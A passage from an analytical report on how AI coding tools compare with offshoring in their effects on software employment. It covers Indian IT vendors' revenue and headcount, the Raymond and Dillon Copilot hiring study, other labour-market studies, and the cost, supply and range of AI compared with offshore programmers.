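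The claim is weaker if some of the AI revenue comes from existing work relabelled as AI. A vendor whose programmers start using an AI assistant on an existing maintenance contract may be able to count the contract as AI work, which would exaggerate both the growth in AI and the decline in everything else. The companies define AI revenue differently, according to EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as 'Anti-AI' Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026). HCLTech's figure covers only what it calls advanced AI, which brought in $219 million in the September quarter, up 28 per cent from the previous quarter. Its total revenue grew by 2.3 per cent, or roughly $84 million, so revenue from its other work grew by about 1 per cent.

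Infosys's 4,600 projects also look small. If they produced all of its AI revenue, they brought in an average of about $90,000 each in the June quarter, enough to pay for a team of about six at Infosys's average revenue per employee. Many may be trials that clients will drop. But trials can lead to larger contracts, and Infosys signed $5.2 billion of large deals in the September quarter, up from $3.6 billion in the June quarter. New business made up about 60 per cent of the value in both quarters. Infosys nevertheless cut its growth forecast for the year from between 1.5 and 3 per cent to between 1 and 2 per cent.

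Another sign of new work would be revenue growing faster than staff. *Has AI broken the Indian IT model*, published by the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, argues that the old link between revenue and headcount visibly broke in the year to March 2026, but Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight says the relationship is still largely linear. TCS's revenue rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to September 2026 and its staff by 0.8 per cent, so revenue per employee rose by 1.6 per cent.

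That small change can't settle the matter. If AI lets three people do the work of four and the client pays a quarter less, revenue per employee stays the same even though the work needs a quarter fewer people. Revenue per employee shows how much of the gain the vendor keeps, and TCS seems to have kept very little.

### Telling AI apart from weak demand

Vendors would have had a hard few years even without AI. Their growth slowed in 2023, before clients could have replaced much work with it, and Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026) attributes the shortage of small projects to weak optional spending as well as AI pressure on prices. Sridhar Vembu, a co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, thinks the rising cost of AI and data centres is one reason for weaker hiring, according to Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount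 Declines Echo Vembu’s IT Hiring Concerns* (2026). A client that spends more of its budget on computing power has less left for programmers, even if AI does none of their work.

Price cuts are the clearest sign of AI's effect, because clients ask for them by arguing that AI makes the work quicker. If a vendor's contracts last four years on average and each renewal cuts the price by 25 to 30 per cent, its existing revenue falls by about 6 to 7 per cent a year. The other revenue of TCS and Infosys declined at a similar rate, about 5 per cent a year. Weak demand and relabelled contracts also contributed to that decline, so 5 per cent is better treated as an upper limit on the revenue AI was costing these two companies in mid-2026. But contracts are getting shorter, which will speed up the repricing.

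TCS could absorb a fall of that size without layoffs, since 13.3 per cent of its IT staff left in the year to September 2026.

Demand also wasn't weak for every vendor. In the June quarter of 2026, TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by between 1 and 3 per cent, while two mid-sized vendors, Persistent and Coforge, grew by 16 per cent and by a third. Some of Coforge's growth may have come from its purchase of Encora, an American engineering company. Phil Fersht of HFS Research, the firm that made the 2016 forecast, says smaller vendors win work by sending senior people quickly and pricing flexibly. A workforce of 600,000 is less of an advantage when AI does more of the routine work. Some of the work the large vendors lost therefore went to other vendors, and those jobs stayed in the industry.

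Exchange rates can hide all this from anyone who reads only the Indian headlines. ANI reports that HCLTech's revenue grew by 13.9 per cent in rupees in the year to June 2026. Because the rupee had lost a good deal of value, growth in dollars was only about 3 per cent. The rupee's fall also made Indian staff cheaper for foreign clients, which probably softened the pressure from AI.

### EPAM and Endava

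The Eastern European vendors went through the same correction after 2022, but not TCS's long slide in 2025. EPAM had about 58,800 employees at the end of 2021, more than half of them in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. A year later the war had forced it to move many of them and leave Russia, but it had 59,300 employees. In 2023 its headcount fell to about 53,150 and its revenue fell from $4.82 billion to $4.69 billion, as clients cut spending.

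EPAM had about 61,200 employees at the end of 2024 and 62,350 in September 2025, but most of the recovery came from buying other companies, chiefly NEORIS, a vendor based in Mexico, and First Derivative, a consultancy for banks. Revenue in the September 2025 quarter was 19 per cent higher than a year earlier, but only about 7 per cent higher without the purchases. Even that rate was faster than the growth of any of the big Indian vendors in 2026. EPAM has also hired heavily in India, which is now one of its largest locations, so its total headcount no longer measures employment in Eastern Europe.

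Endava, a London-based vendor with many of its engineers in Romania and Moldova, did worse. Its revenue fell from £795 million in the year to June 2023 to £741 million the year after, then recovered to £772 million in the year to June 2025. Over those two years its staff fell from about 12,100 to 11,500, even though it bought GalaxE, an American company with a large Indian office, in 2024. Most of the fall in revenue came too early to blame on AI. AI could better explain why staff fell in the last of those years, when revenue was rising again, but Endava may have been cutting people it had kept through the bad year.

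### Captive centres

If clients were moving work from vendors to their own Indian offices, known as captive centres, the vendors could shrink while Indian employment grew. National figures suggest that this is happening. Multibagg AI, a stock-market commentary site, cites Nasscom data in which the whole industry added 135,000 people in 2026 and reached 5.9 million, mainly because captive centres expanded for the third year in a row. If that covers the year to March, when the five big vendors lost 7,389 people, the rest of the industry gained more than 140,000.

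Not all of those jobs came from the vendors. A client may expand its Indian office to build something new or to replace staff at home, and the total doesn't separate these jobs from work taken back from TCS. The growth is also unsteady. The same site cites Xpheno data showing a sharp fall in captive centres' hiring in April 2026. Business Today's *Tech layoffs in India in 2026* (2026) reports that more than 18,000 Indian technology jobs are at risk during the year, some of them at multinationals' Indian offices. Even if employers cut all of those jobs, the loss would equal about an eighth of the reported growth.

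Surveys of job adverts appear to conflict. Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026) reported in June that India had the fewest technology openings in over two years. IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) reported in August that demand for technology work had risen by 10 per cent in a year, while demand for entry-level IT roles had eased. Both can be right if banks, retailers and captive centres were hiring experienced engineers while vendors advertised less, but the two surveys may have counted different jobs.

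AI may also change the choice between a vendor and a captive centre. Industry executives told Reuters that they had lost some work altogether because customers used AI to bring it in-house, and a small office with good tools can now do what once took a vendor's large team. Work has also moved the other way. In October 2026 TCS announced that it would take over the Indian captive centre of Best Buy, an American electronics retailer. According to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026), Krithivasan called this and a deal with Porsche a new kind of partnership that would help TCS build AI products it could reuse. Such transfers can change the statistics without changing the work, as when Netscaler took on its contractor's developers.

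### American measures since 2025

The United States has made it more expensive to bring Indian programmers to American offices. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for workers outside the country to get the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. Renewals are exempt. In December a federal judge in Washington upheld the payment. The government also replaced the random H-1B lottery with one that favours higher-paid jobs. This hurts vendors because many of the people they send earn less than other H-1B workers.

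The $100,000 fee adds about $17.50 an hour when spread over a three-year visa at 1,900 working hours a year. In a team with three people onsite and seven in India, like the one priced with Heeks's figures, it would add about $5 to the average hourly rate if all three were newly arrived. Vendors can avoid the fee by hiring Americans or doing more work in India, so it may move abroad some jobs it was meant to keep in the United States.

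The order was to last twelve months unless the president extended it, but visa costs were still affecting vendors in October 2026. Business Standard reported that tougher visa policies had led them to hire more subcontractors in the United States. TCS said its use of subcontractors had risen in India as well as overseas, and that visa costs were only part of the reason.

A tax on the offshore work itself would matter more. In September 2025 Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio introduced the HIRE Act, which would charge American companies 25 per cent on payments to foreigners for services that benefit American consumers, and stop them deducting those payments from their taxable profits. With corporate tax at 21 per cent, the two measures would raise the after-tax cost of an Indian contract by more than half and remove much of the saving left after the cost of extra coordination. The bill went to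 the Senate Finance Committee. In October 2026 vendors and analysts attributed the industry's troubles to visas, weak demand and AI, not to a new tax.

Under a less famous change that did become law in July 2025, American companies can again deduct the full cost of developing software at home in the year they spend it, but must spread the cost of developing it abroad over fifteen years. A company that spends $1 million on development in Bangalore can deduct about $33,000 of it in the first year. It deducts the rest later, so at an interest rate of 8 per cent the delay costs it about 8.5 cents for every dollar it spends. The rule applies to captive centres and to contractors who build software for the client to own. The added cost is small compared with the quarter or half that offshoring saves, and is more likely to affect where a company puts its next team than to bring an existing one home.

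## What AI has done to the hiring of software workers, 2022 to 2026

Companies that send work to Infosys and EPAM also employ programmers at home, and they have hired fewer since 2022. Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38 per cent of American programmers. The average firm hired 55 technical workers a quarter in 2022 and 39 in 2024, a fall of 29 per cent.

Technical hiring started falling in March 2022, when the American central bank was beginning to raise interest rates and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT that November, and Microsoft began selling GitHub Copilot to large companies two months later. AI may have reduced hiring too, but researchers have to separate its effect from everything else that was reducing hiring.

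### A natural experiment with contract dates

Raymond and Dillon used the simplest method, comparing companies that bought Copilot with companies that didn't, and got contradictory results. After ChatGPT's release, hiring fell about 10 per cent further at the buyers than at the other firms, yet the buyers' technical workforce ended up 6.7 per cent larger. Both results come from the boom before Copilot. The buyers had hired unusually fast in 2021, so their hiring had further to fall, and they kept most of those workers.

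The researchers solved this by using the dates of the firms' contract reviews. All the firms already stored and reviewed their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Each firm's contract had a scheduled review, at which its lawyers, security staff and buyers met GitHub's salespeople. Buying a new product between reviews meant bringing all those people together again, so firms were more likely to buy Copilot once their review was due. The firms had agreed to the review dates before Copilot went on sale.

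If one of two similar banks has its review in February 2023 and the other in December, the first will probably get Copilot sooner, for a reason unrelated to its hiring plans. If its hiring then drops below the second bank's, Copilot is the likely cause. Raymond and Dillon made this comparison across all the firms, using employment records that the data company Revelio Labs compiles mainly from LinkedIn profiles.

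A year after their reviews, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting, and they were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month. Only about one firm in five had bought Copilot because of the review. If those firms account for the whole fall, their monthly hiring fell by 34 per cent and their quarterly hiring by 29 per cent. The quarterly figure matches the general fall in hiring only by coincidence.

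The 29 per cent estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error from a 61 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise. The 7.6 per cent figure is more certain, but only just distinguishable from zero.

Raymond and Dillon found no clear rise in departures and could rule out an increase of more than about 12 per cent. The total technical workforce also hardly changed, which is unsurprising because the average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6 per cent cut in hiring left it with 16 fewer people after a year, or 2 per cent. Advertised technical jobs fell by 14 per cent but stayed open for as long as before, which suggests that firms wanted fewer people and were not simply struggling to find them.

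Two checks support attributing the decline in technical hiring to Copilot. Contract reviews held before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, so the decline was not just the result of annual budget cuts that coincided with the reviews. Firms also kept hiring accountants at the same rate after the later reviews, which makes a general hiring freeze unlikely.

### Junior coders and everyone else

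To find out which jobs were affected, the researchers had an AI model read job descriptions from before Copilot and score how much of each job consisted of writing, testing, explaining and debugging code. Software engineers scored 47 per cent, application developers 36, data engineers 33 and quality assurance engineers 22. Infrastructure engineers scored 19 per cent, cybersecurity engineers 15, systems engineers 7 and design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and other products, 5.

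Hiring fell for juniors in jobs with a lot of coding, but it did not fall more for juniors in general or in the jobs with the most coding overall. Among firms that the review led to buy Copilot, hiring of junior software engineers dropped by about 40 per cent. Before Copilot, 72 per cent of junior technical hires went into the four most code-intensive roles, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting it cut the share to 52 per cent.

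They detected no fall in the hiring of experienced software engineers. However, their central estimate for that group is a 15 per cent drop, too imprecise to distinguish from no change, so the result doesn't show that hiring held steady. At firms that had reached their review, junior hiring in the four code-intensive roles fell by about 16 per cent relative to junior hiring in the other four, and that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

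Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior coding jobs consist largely of separate tasks that a manager can specify, hand to someone and check easily. Experienced engineers write code too, but they also design systems, judge what the business needs and take responsibility for the result. An AI assistant that speeds up their coding may leave them more time for these other duties, or let them do work they used to give to juniors.

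Firms also became choosier about experienced software engineers. New hires had on average 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Hiring from outside fell by about 13 per cent, while the number of posts filled internally did not fall.

### Did Copilot move hiring to India?

An AI assistant could make offshore programmers more attractive by helping them read unfamiliar code and understand instructions in a second language. It could also make them less necessary, if AI is best at the kind of work companies send to India. Raymond and Dillon looked for either effect at the 4,509 firms in their sample that already had staff in India.

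A year after the contract review, technical hiring was about 3 per cent lower in the firms' home countries and 6 per cent lower in India. The Indian estimate is imprecise, ranging from a 35 per cent fall to a 36 per cent rise. Raymond and Dillon found no sign of a shift towards India, but they could not have detected a moderate one. They also counted only the firms' own employees, so they would have missed a company that stopped hiring juniors and gave their work to TCS.

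### How much of the slump Copilot explains

Raymond and Dillon also estimated Copilot's share of the general fall in hiring, which was about 16 people per firm per quarter. That share depends on which firms the estimates apply to.

| Assumption | Hires lost per firm per quarter | Share of the fall, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm cut hiring by the average effect of reaching a review | 1.7 | 10% |
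| Only firms that the review led to buy Copilot made the larger cut | 3.0 | 19% |
| Every firm that bought Copilot made the larger cut | 8.1 | 51% |

The last line relies most on assumption, because firms that bought Copilot without waiting for a review may have reacted differently from those that waited, and the researchers could not measure their reaction. They treat all three shares as illustrations. They also found that at firms that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell by a third between January 2022 and December 2024, from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent of staff, which shows how strong the other causes were.

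Their data also end in June 2025. Until then Copilot mainly answered programmers' questions about code and suggested code as they typed. Coding agents, which can carry out a whole task by writing code, running it and fixing what fails, reached large companies later. Anthropic launched the enterprise version of its agent, Claude Code, in August 2025, and its rival Cursor followed in October.

### Why other studies get different answers

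The best-known evidence on young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. The first group was therefore 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace with the second. Older workers showed no such gap.

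As in Raymond and Dillon's study, the gap came from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology gives a plausible reason. Firing people means paying severance, hurting morale and losing the unwritten knowledge a company needs to use AI well, while ordinary turnover shrinks the workforce within a few years anyway.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, not companies that did and did not use AI, so anything else that hurt young office workers could produce the same gap. Excluding computer jobs or technology companies made little difference, and neither did allowing for interest rates. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the estimate, from 18 to 9 per cent in the measure they used for this test. They note that this result is hard to interpret, because AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge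 people learn at university.

The ADP payroll figures may also overstate the national gap between the most and least exposed young workers. From 2022 to 2024, that gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services, which employ many software workers, the two sources nearly agreed, at 23 and 21 points. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary the same researchers published with the revision, adds that their estimates became more sensitive to technical choices once they allowed for changes in each firm's overall hiring. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

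*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. It covers about 281,000 American firms and counts as adopters the 10,433 that had advertised a job dedicated to bringing generative AI into the company's work. Junior employment at the adopters fell by about 9 per cent relative to the other firms in the six quarters after the start of 2023, while senior employment kept growing as before.

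These firms chose to adopt AI, a problem Raymond and Dillon designed their study to avoid. Hosseini and Lichtinger reduce it by comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm, so a bad year for the whole firm cannot explain the result. Sending junior work abroad still could, because it would cut junior jobs but not senior ones. Their records cover only jobs in the United States, so they would not show any replacements hired in Bangalore.

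The fall also began early, when few companies could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that firms stopped hiring juniors whose work they expected AI to do soon. If the firms expected too much, some of those jobs could come back. In Raymond and Dillon's data, hiring fell about five months after a contract review. That timing fits a response to the tool itself somewhat better, though managers' expectations could also have played a part.

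Studies that count everyone in an occupation find smaller effects, or none. In *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), two Federal Reserve economists found that the number of American coders was still growing, but about 3 per cent a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. To account for changes in each industry, they estimated how many coders it would have employed if coders had remained a fixed share of its workforce. If banks cut 2 per cent of all their staff, for example, a 2 per cent fall in their coders is attributed to the industry, and only a larger fall is treated as specific to coders.

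A slowdown of 3 per cent a year leaves about 9 per cent fewer coders after three years than there would otherwise have been. The shortfall in young workers can't explain all of that. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so if their share among coders is similar, a 19 per cent shortfall would reduce the total by only about 2 per cent. Something therefore also held back the number of older coders. This may not have been AI, since offshoring would also lower coders' share of each industry's workforce.

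Crane and Soto also cite the Danish economists Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked workers' use of chatbots to official employment records and found little effect on pay or jobs. Their study covers people in work, so it is likely to miss people like the young Americans whom companies never hired. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) cites an American study in which employment rose by 10 per cent in the two years after firms adopted AI, mostly at the firms that spent the most on it per employee. Raymond and Dillon's simple comparison produced a similar result for headcount, because fast-growing firms buy new tools first.

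Pay has moved much less than employment in the ADP data, though young software developers' pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' for a time after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this may be partly because companies hired fewer of their lowest-paid engineers.

### Software jobs in 2026 and the arrival of agents

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers counted 248,000 programmers in 2017 and about 133,000 in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. The occupation had lost almost half its jobs before AI could have had much effect, although changes in job titles account for part of the fall. By May 2023 there were about 120,000 programmers. Over the same year the number of software developers rose from about 1.53 million to 1.66 million, so the old pattern of fewer programmers and more developers continued at first. Crane and Soto's figures, which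 cover later dates, show that growth in coding jobs as a whole slowed but did not stop.

Technology companies had 264,000 job openings in 2026, up 16 per cent since the start of the year but still 45 per cent below the 2022 peak, according to counts from the job-tracking site TrueUp cited by the technology investor Tomasz Tunguz. Tunguz (2026) calls this a reset to a lower baseline, and thinks a team that would once have added two engineers now uses coding agents to finish the work with the people it has.

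The recovery has done little for beginners. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, found that senior roles made up 71 per cent of the net rise in American software job adverts between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 per cent of the rise, and some adverts fell into both groups. According to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), software job listings in the United States rose by 15 per cent while employment of young developers fell by 20 per cent.

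By November the recovery had slowed. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) combines TrueUp's job openings with records of job changes for 124 million professionals and concludes that demand for engineers has stalled, although demand for product managers, who decide what a product should do, has held up well.

Vacancies also seem to be falling outside junior coding. Gibson (2026), in *AI and employment*, describes a report that found fewer vacancies in the occupations most at risk from AI, including posts that require several years' experience. Curry (2026), in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26.4% as AI Roles Grow*, reports a steep fall in cybersecurity, where Raymond and Dillon had seen no drop in junior hiring up to mid-2025. Agents that can do more than write code might explain both declines, but so might tighter budgets, and adverts alone are not enough to tell which.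 Adverts have also become a less reliable measure of hiring, because AI makes it easy for employers to write them with little intention of hiring.

No published study of coding agents yet has evidence as convincing as the contract reviews. The ADP figures cover most of the agents' first year, so they offer a rough check. The shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs reached 15 per cent in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, an average of 5.6 points a year. It then grew by 4 points in eleven months, or about 4.4 points a year. The figures are rounded, so the pace may not have slowed, but it did not jump when agents arrived. A sudden change among programmers could still be hidden, because the figures cover all exposed occupations.

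### AI or offshoring?

Companies increasingly say that AI is the reason for their job cuts. According to The Irish Times (2026), the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas had linked more than 180,000 corporate job losses to AI since May 2023, including 112,000 in the first seven months or so of 2026. That is about 16,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count also relies on the reasons companies give, and a company has an incentive to cite AI rather than admit that it hired too many people. The consultancy Oxford Economics suspects some firms of doing this, Fortune (2026) reported in January.

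Some critics think the real reason for job cuts attributed to AI is offshoring. The clearest recent dispute, described in *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026), is in Australia. The airline Qantas announced it would cut 850 jobs and outsource some corporate work overseas, as part of an AI-based overhaul with the consultancy Accenture. The Australian Services Union accused it of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Telstra, a telecoms company, also cut roles in its AI venture with Accenture and moved some of the work to India.

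In both cases, AI and offshoring were part of the same plan. A company might use AI to do half of a department's work and send the rest to India, and its managers could honestly describe the change as either AI adoption or offshoring. The Australian cases also involve corporate functions more than programming.

The evidence for American technology companies is weaker. IBTimes UK's *Big Tech to Offshore More Jobs to India in 2026* quotes an anonymous employee who said that a third of the team had lost their jobs and that the same positions were opening in India. This matches the pattern critics describe, but it is one person's account. Bloomberry's *Amazon says layoffs are due to AI. The data says offshoring* responds to Amazon's decision to cut 14,000 corporate jobs. It sorts every Amazon job advert since 2020 by whether the job was in an expensive country, such as the United States or Canada.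 Amazon said it wanted less bureaucracy and more resources for AI, which is different from saying that AI could do those people's jobs.

A rising share of job adverts in low-wage countries does not prove that work has moved there. Suppose a company advertises 100 jobs in the United States and 50 in India one year, and 50 in each country the next. India's share rises from a third to a half, although the company is advertising no more jobs there. Showing that the jobs moved would require evidence that the company was hiring more people in India for the same kinds of work it was cutting at home.

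Several kinds of data would help distinguish the effects of AI from those of offshoring and weak demand. The table shows what we would expect to see if each were the only cause.

| What to measure | AI does the work | The work moves to India | Demand is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior coding hires at home | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| The same company's coding hires in India, and its spending on Indian vendors | Flat or falling | Rise | Fall |
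| Jobs exposed to AI that nobody can do remotely | Fall | No change | Fall |
| Amount of software the company produces | Steady or rising | Steady | Falls |

Most news reports give only the first line, which is the same for all three explanations.

The evidence on whether programming work has moved to India is mixed. Raymond and Dillon found no rise in firms' own Indian hiring after Copilot, though their estimate has the wide margin already described. Oracle, a large American software company, has cut jobs in India as well as at home. Free Press Journal's *AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that Oracle's second round of layoffs in 2026 affected as many as 3,000 people in India, with product engineering among the worst-hit teams, after its total workforce had fallen by 13 per cent in a year. Oracle doesn't appear to be moving its programming there. But captive centres in India have grown recently,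 so a good deal of work could have moved to them.

The Japanese bank Nomura found 83,100 AI-related hires in India since 2022, compared with 31,921 jobs lost to layoffs and attrition, according to The Next Web's *In India, AI is creating more jobs than it destroys, Nomura finds* (2026). Those hires equal only about 1.4 per cent of the Indian industry's jobs. The count doesn't confirm the offshoring explanation, because it doesn't show whether any of the hires replaced a worker in another country.

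Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, young people's employment grew more slowly where AI could do more of the work. Companies cannot easily offshore these jobs, so offshoring alone cannot explain the general pattern. The finding doesn't rule out offshoring as the explanation in software, where nearly every job can be done remotely.

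The contract reviews provide the strongest argument that AI caused part of the decline in software hiring. Offshoring could explain the fall in junior hiring that Raymond and Dillon found only if companies had started moving work abroad shortly after their GitHub reviews, whatever month those fell in. It is hard to see why they would have, apart from Copilot. But by the same calculation, between about half and nine-tenths of the 2022 to 2024 fall had other causes. These include interest rates, the end of the pandemic boom and a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive for American companies, and could include offshoring.

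Better data would need to track each company's jobs by country and occupation, and include the work it buys from vendors. Researchers could use Revelio's profiles much as Tambe and Hitt used online profiles to study offshoring, but this would again leave out vendors' employees. The US government's survey of mass layoffs, which collected data on work moved abroad, ended in 2013.

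## Where AI resembles offshoring and where it does not

Researchers have trouble separating the effects of AI and offshoring in hiring figures, partly because companies use both to spend less on programming. A manager can send the work to Bangalore or give it to a coding agent.

Offshoring and AI both suit work that a client can specify, hand over and check. Offshore vendors began with programs written from a finished specification, and Raymond and Dillon think AI has affected junior coders first because their jobs consist largely of such tasks. Tambe and Hitt found signs of the same pattern under offshoring, since companies with Indian offices had more experienced American staff than other companies did. In India, however, vendors were shedding mid-career staff in maintenance and manual testing in 2026, so AI seems to affect standardised work first, whether junior or more experienced staff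 do it.

### Do the old failures come back?

Oren Eini, writing as Ayende, likened AI models to overseas development shops, and he expects AI to bring back the discipline that offshoring demanded. Clients who succeeded with offshoring wrote detailed specifications, divided the work into pieces they could review, and read the code that came back. Eini thinks people who use AI must do the same, because vague instructions produce vague code, and code that looks right can fail once customers use it. Work that took six months might now take six hours, which leaves most of the effort in specifying and checking. Programmers used to learn much about a problem while writing the code, and now they have to learn it separately.

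When the vendor in Bangalore rewrote the bank report, the bank's analyst spent 180 hours on the project, compared with 60 hours when New York colleagues did the programming. Suppose a coding agent does the programming instead, for $100 in computing charges.

| | New York | India | AI, with as much of the analyst's time as India | AI, with half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | $3,600 | $10,800 | $10,800 | $5,400 |
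| Programming | $25,200 | $10,000 | $100 | $100 |
| Total | $28,800 | $20,800 | $10,900 | $5,500 |

Even if the agent needs as much help as the Indian vendor did, the bank saves 62 per cent with AI, compared with 28 per cent with the vendor. The analyst could spend another 298 hours on the project, more than seven weeks, before AI cost as much as doing the work in New York. With the vendor, 133 extra hours were enough to eliminate the saving. Eini is right that specifying and checking the work become the main expense with AI, since the analyst's time is nearly the whole bill, but they are much less likely to eliminate the saving than they were with the vendor.

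An agent would probably need less help than the vendor. If the bank gives it access, it can read the old program and the file layouts, so the analyst doesn't have to explain them. It can run the old and new programs on the same months of loans and list every difference. If its first version counts 30 days from the wrong date, it can fix that in minutes. But the files may not record what the clerk in the loans department knew about branch 999, and somebody at the bank still has to decide whether to repeat the old report's mistake.

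Quick, inexpensive retries help most when clients don't know what they want until they see it. A bank that wanted a report predicting which loans would go bad would probably want something different after seeing the first version. Each revision by a vendor took days and added to the bill, but with an agent, the managers can look at five versions in an afternoon and work out what they want by rejecting four. This weakens Eini's argument about specification.

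Retrying does not improve the checking, though. Suppose the bank's automated tests pass every correct program and also one wrong program in ten. On an easy task, where half of the agent's attempts are correct, 100 attempts produce 50 correct programs and 5 wrong ones that pass, so about one passing program in eleven is wrong. On a hard task, where only 5 attempts in 100 are correct, 9 or 10 wrong programs pass alongside the 5 correct ones, so about two in three are wrong. The agent needs about seven attempts on average to get a program past the tests on the hard task. No vendor could afford to write a program that many times, but an agent can keep trying. A client that relies on tests alone will therefore receive a program for almost every task, and the programs for hard tasks will usually be wrong. Eini also insisted that a person read the code, and that advice holds up better than his advice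 on specifications.

Eini also objects to plans to build large systems with many specialised agents, such as one for the database and another for the screens. He thinks designing the parts to be independent matters more than improving how agents pass messages. Offshoring relied on the same kind of modularisation, but integration was still the hardest stage of the distributed project that Herbsleb and Grinter studied. AI may have an advantage if companies divide the work less finely. Changes across Lucent's sites took longer because they involved more people, and a single agent that can edit the whole system doesn't need to find an expert in another country.

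### Price

Offshore programmers became more expensive as more clients hired them, quickly in Ukraine and more slowly in India, whereas AI has become cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe how the research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

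None of the five benchmarks tests programming. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which does include software engineering, finds that the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Roodman and Bye estimate that the decline slows from 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium for something no competitor offers. Even at the slower rate, a job that costs $100 now would cost about $4.50 in two years.

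Clients' bills may not fall with the price, because people move to better models and give them longer tasks. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The price also excludes the pay of the people who check the work. In the bank example, another 13-fold fall would take only $92 off a bill of $10,900. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article expected the price of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly than the price of benchmark answers. Another, Nils Lehr, suggested that investors are subsidizing part of the fall by covering the AI companies' losses. If so, some prices could rise when investors want their money back.

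### Supply

Employment at Indian software exporters grew by about 34 per cent a year between 1995 and 2005, which was very fast for an industry that needs engineers with four-year degrees. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates the world's capacity to run AI agents from chip sales and chip performance. At India's rate, a 4.6-fold increase in employment would have taken just over five years.

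Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many hours AI agents could work on the chips that manufacturers can make. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, so they used projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate the number of chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Running day and night, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The whole Indian IT industry employs 5.9 million people. With a model that needs less computing power, the same hardware could match the hours of about 8 billion full-time workers.

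These figures count hours rather than finished work, and they depend on customer demand. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the hardware earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. At their recent rate of growth, the leading AI companies would reach about $1 trillion in annual revenue by the end of 2027. Either demand will grow much faster than it has, prices will fall further, or much of the hardware will be used for something other than paid work.

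*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A shortage would raise the price of AI, as demand for programmers raised pay in Kyiv and Bangalore. The AI shortage would probably end sooner, because companies can build data centres in a few years, while India took about fifteen years to expand its engineering colleges.

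### Range

Offshore vendors also widened the range of work they could do, but slowly. After a decade, programming still made up more than half of India's software exports.

The best comparable measure for AI covers freelance work in general, not just software. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index was published in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. Offshoring vendors learned new kinds of work one client at a time, whereas a new model gives every customer the wider range at once.

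The index covers freelance projects, which start with a written brief and end with a file the client can judge. Such work is the easiest to hand over, so the index is weaker evidence about jobs in which someone has to find out what the client needs. The same month, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2 and five other models on tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A model can match professionals on two-fifths of separate projects and still be unable to replace a colleague, and a manager who doesn't know in advance which two-fifths has to check all the work.

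Blodgett argues in *Copilot Is Outsourcing 2.0* that engineers do more than type code. That was a good objection when coding assistants only typed code. It is weaker against agents that can already do two-fifths of the projects in an index spanning several professions, though Epoch AI's test gives it some support for now.

### Who earns the money

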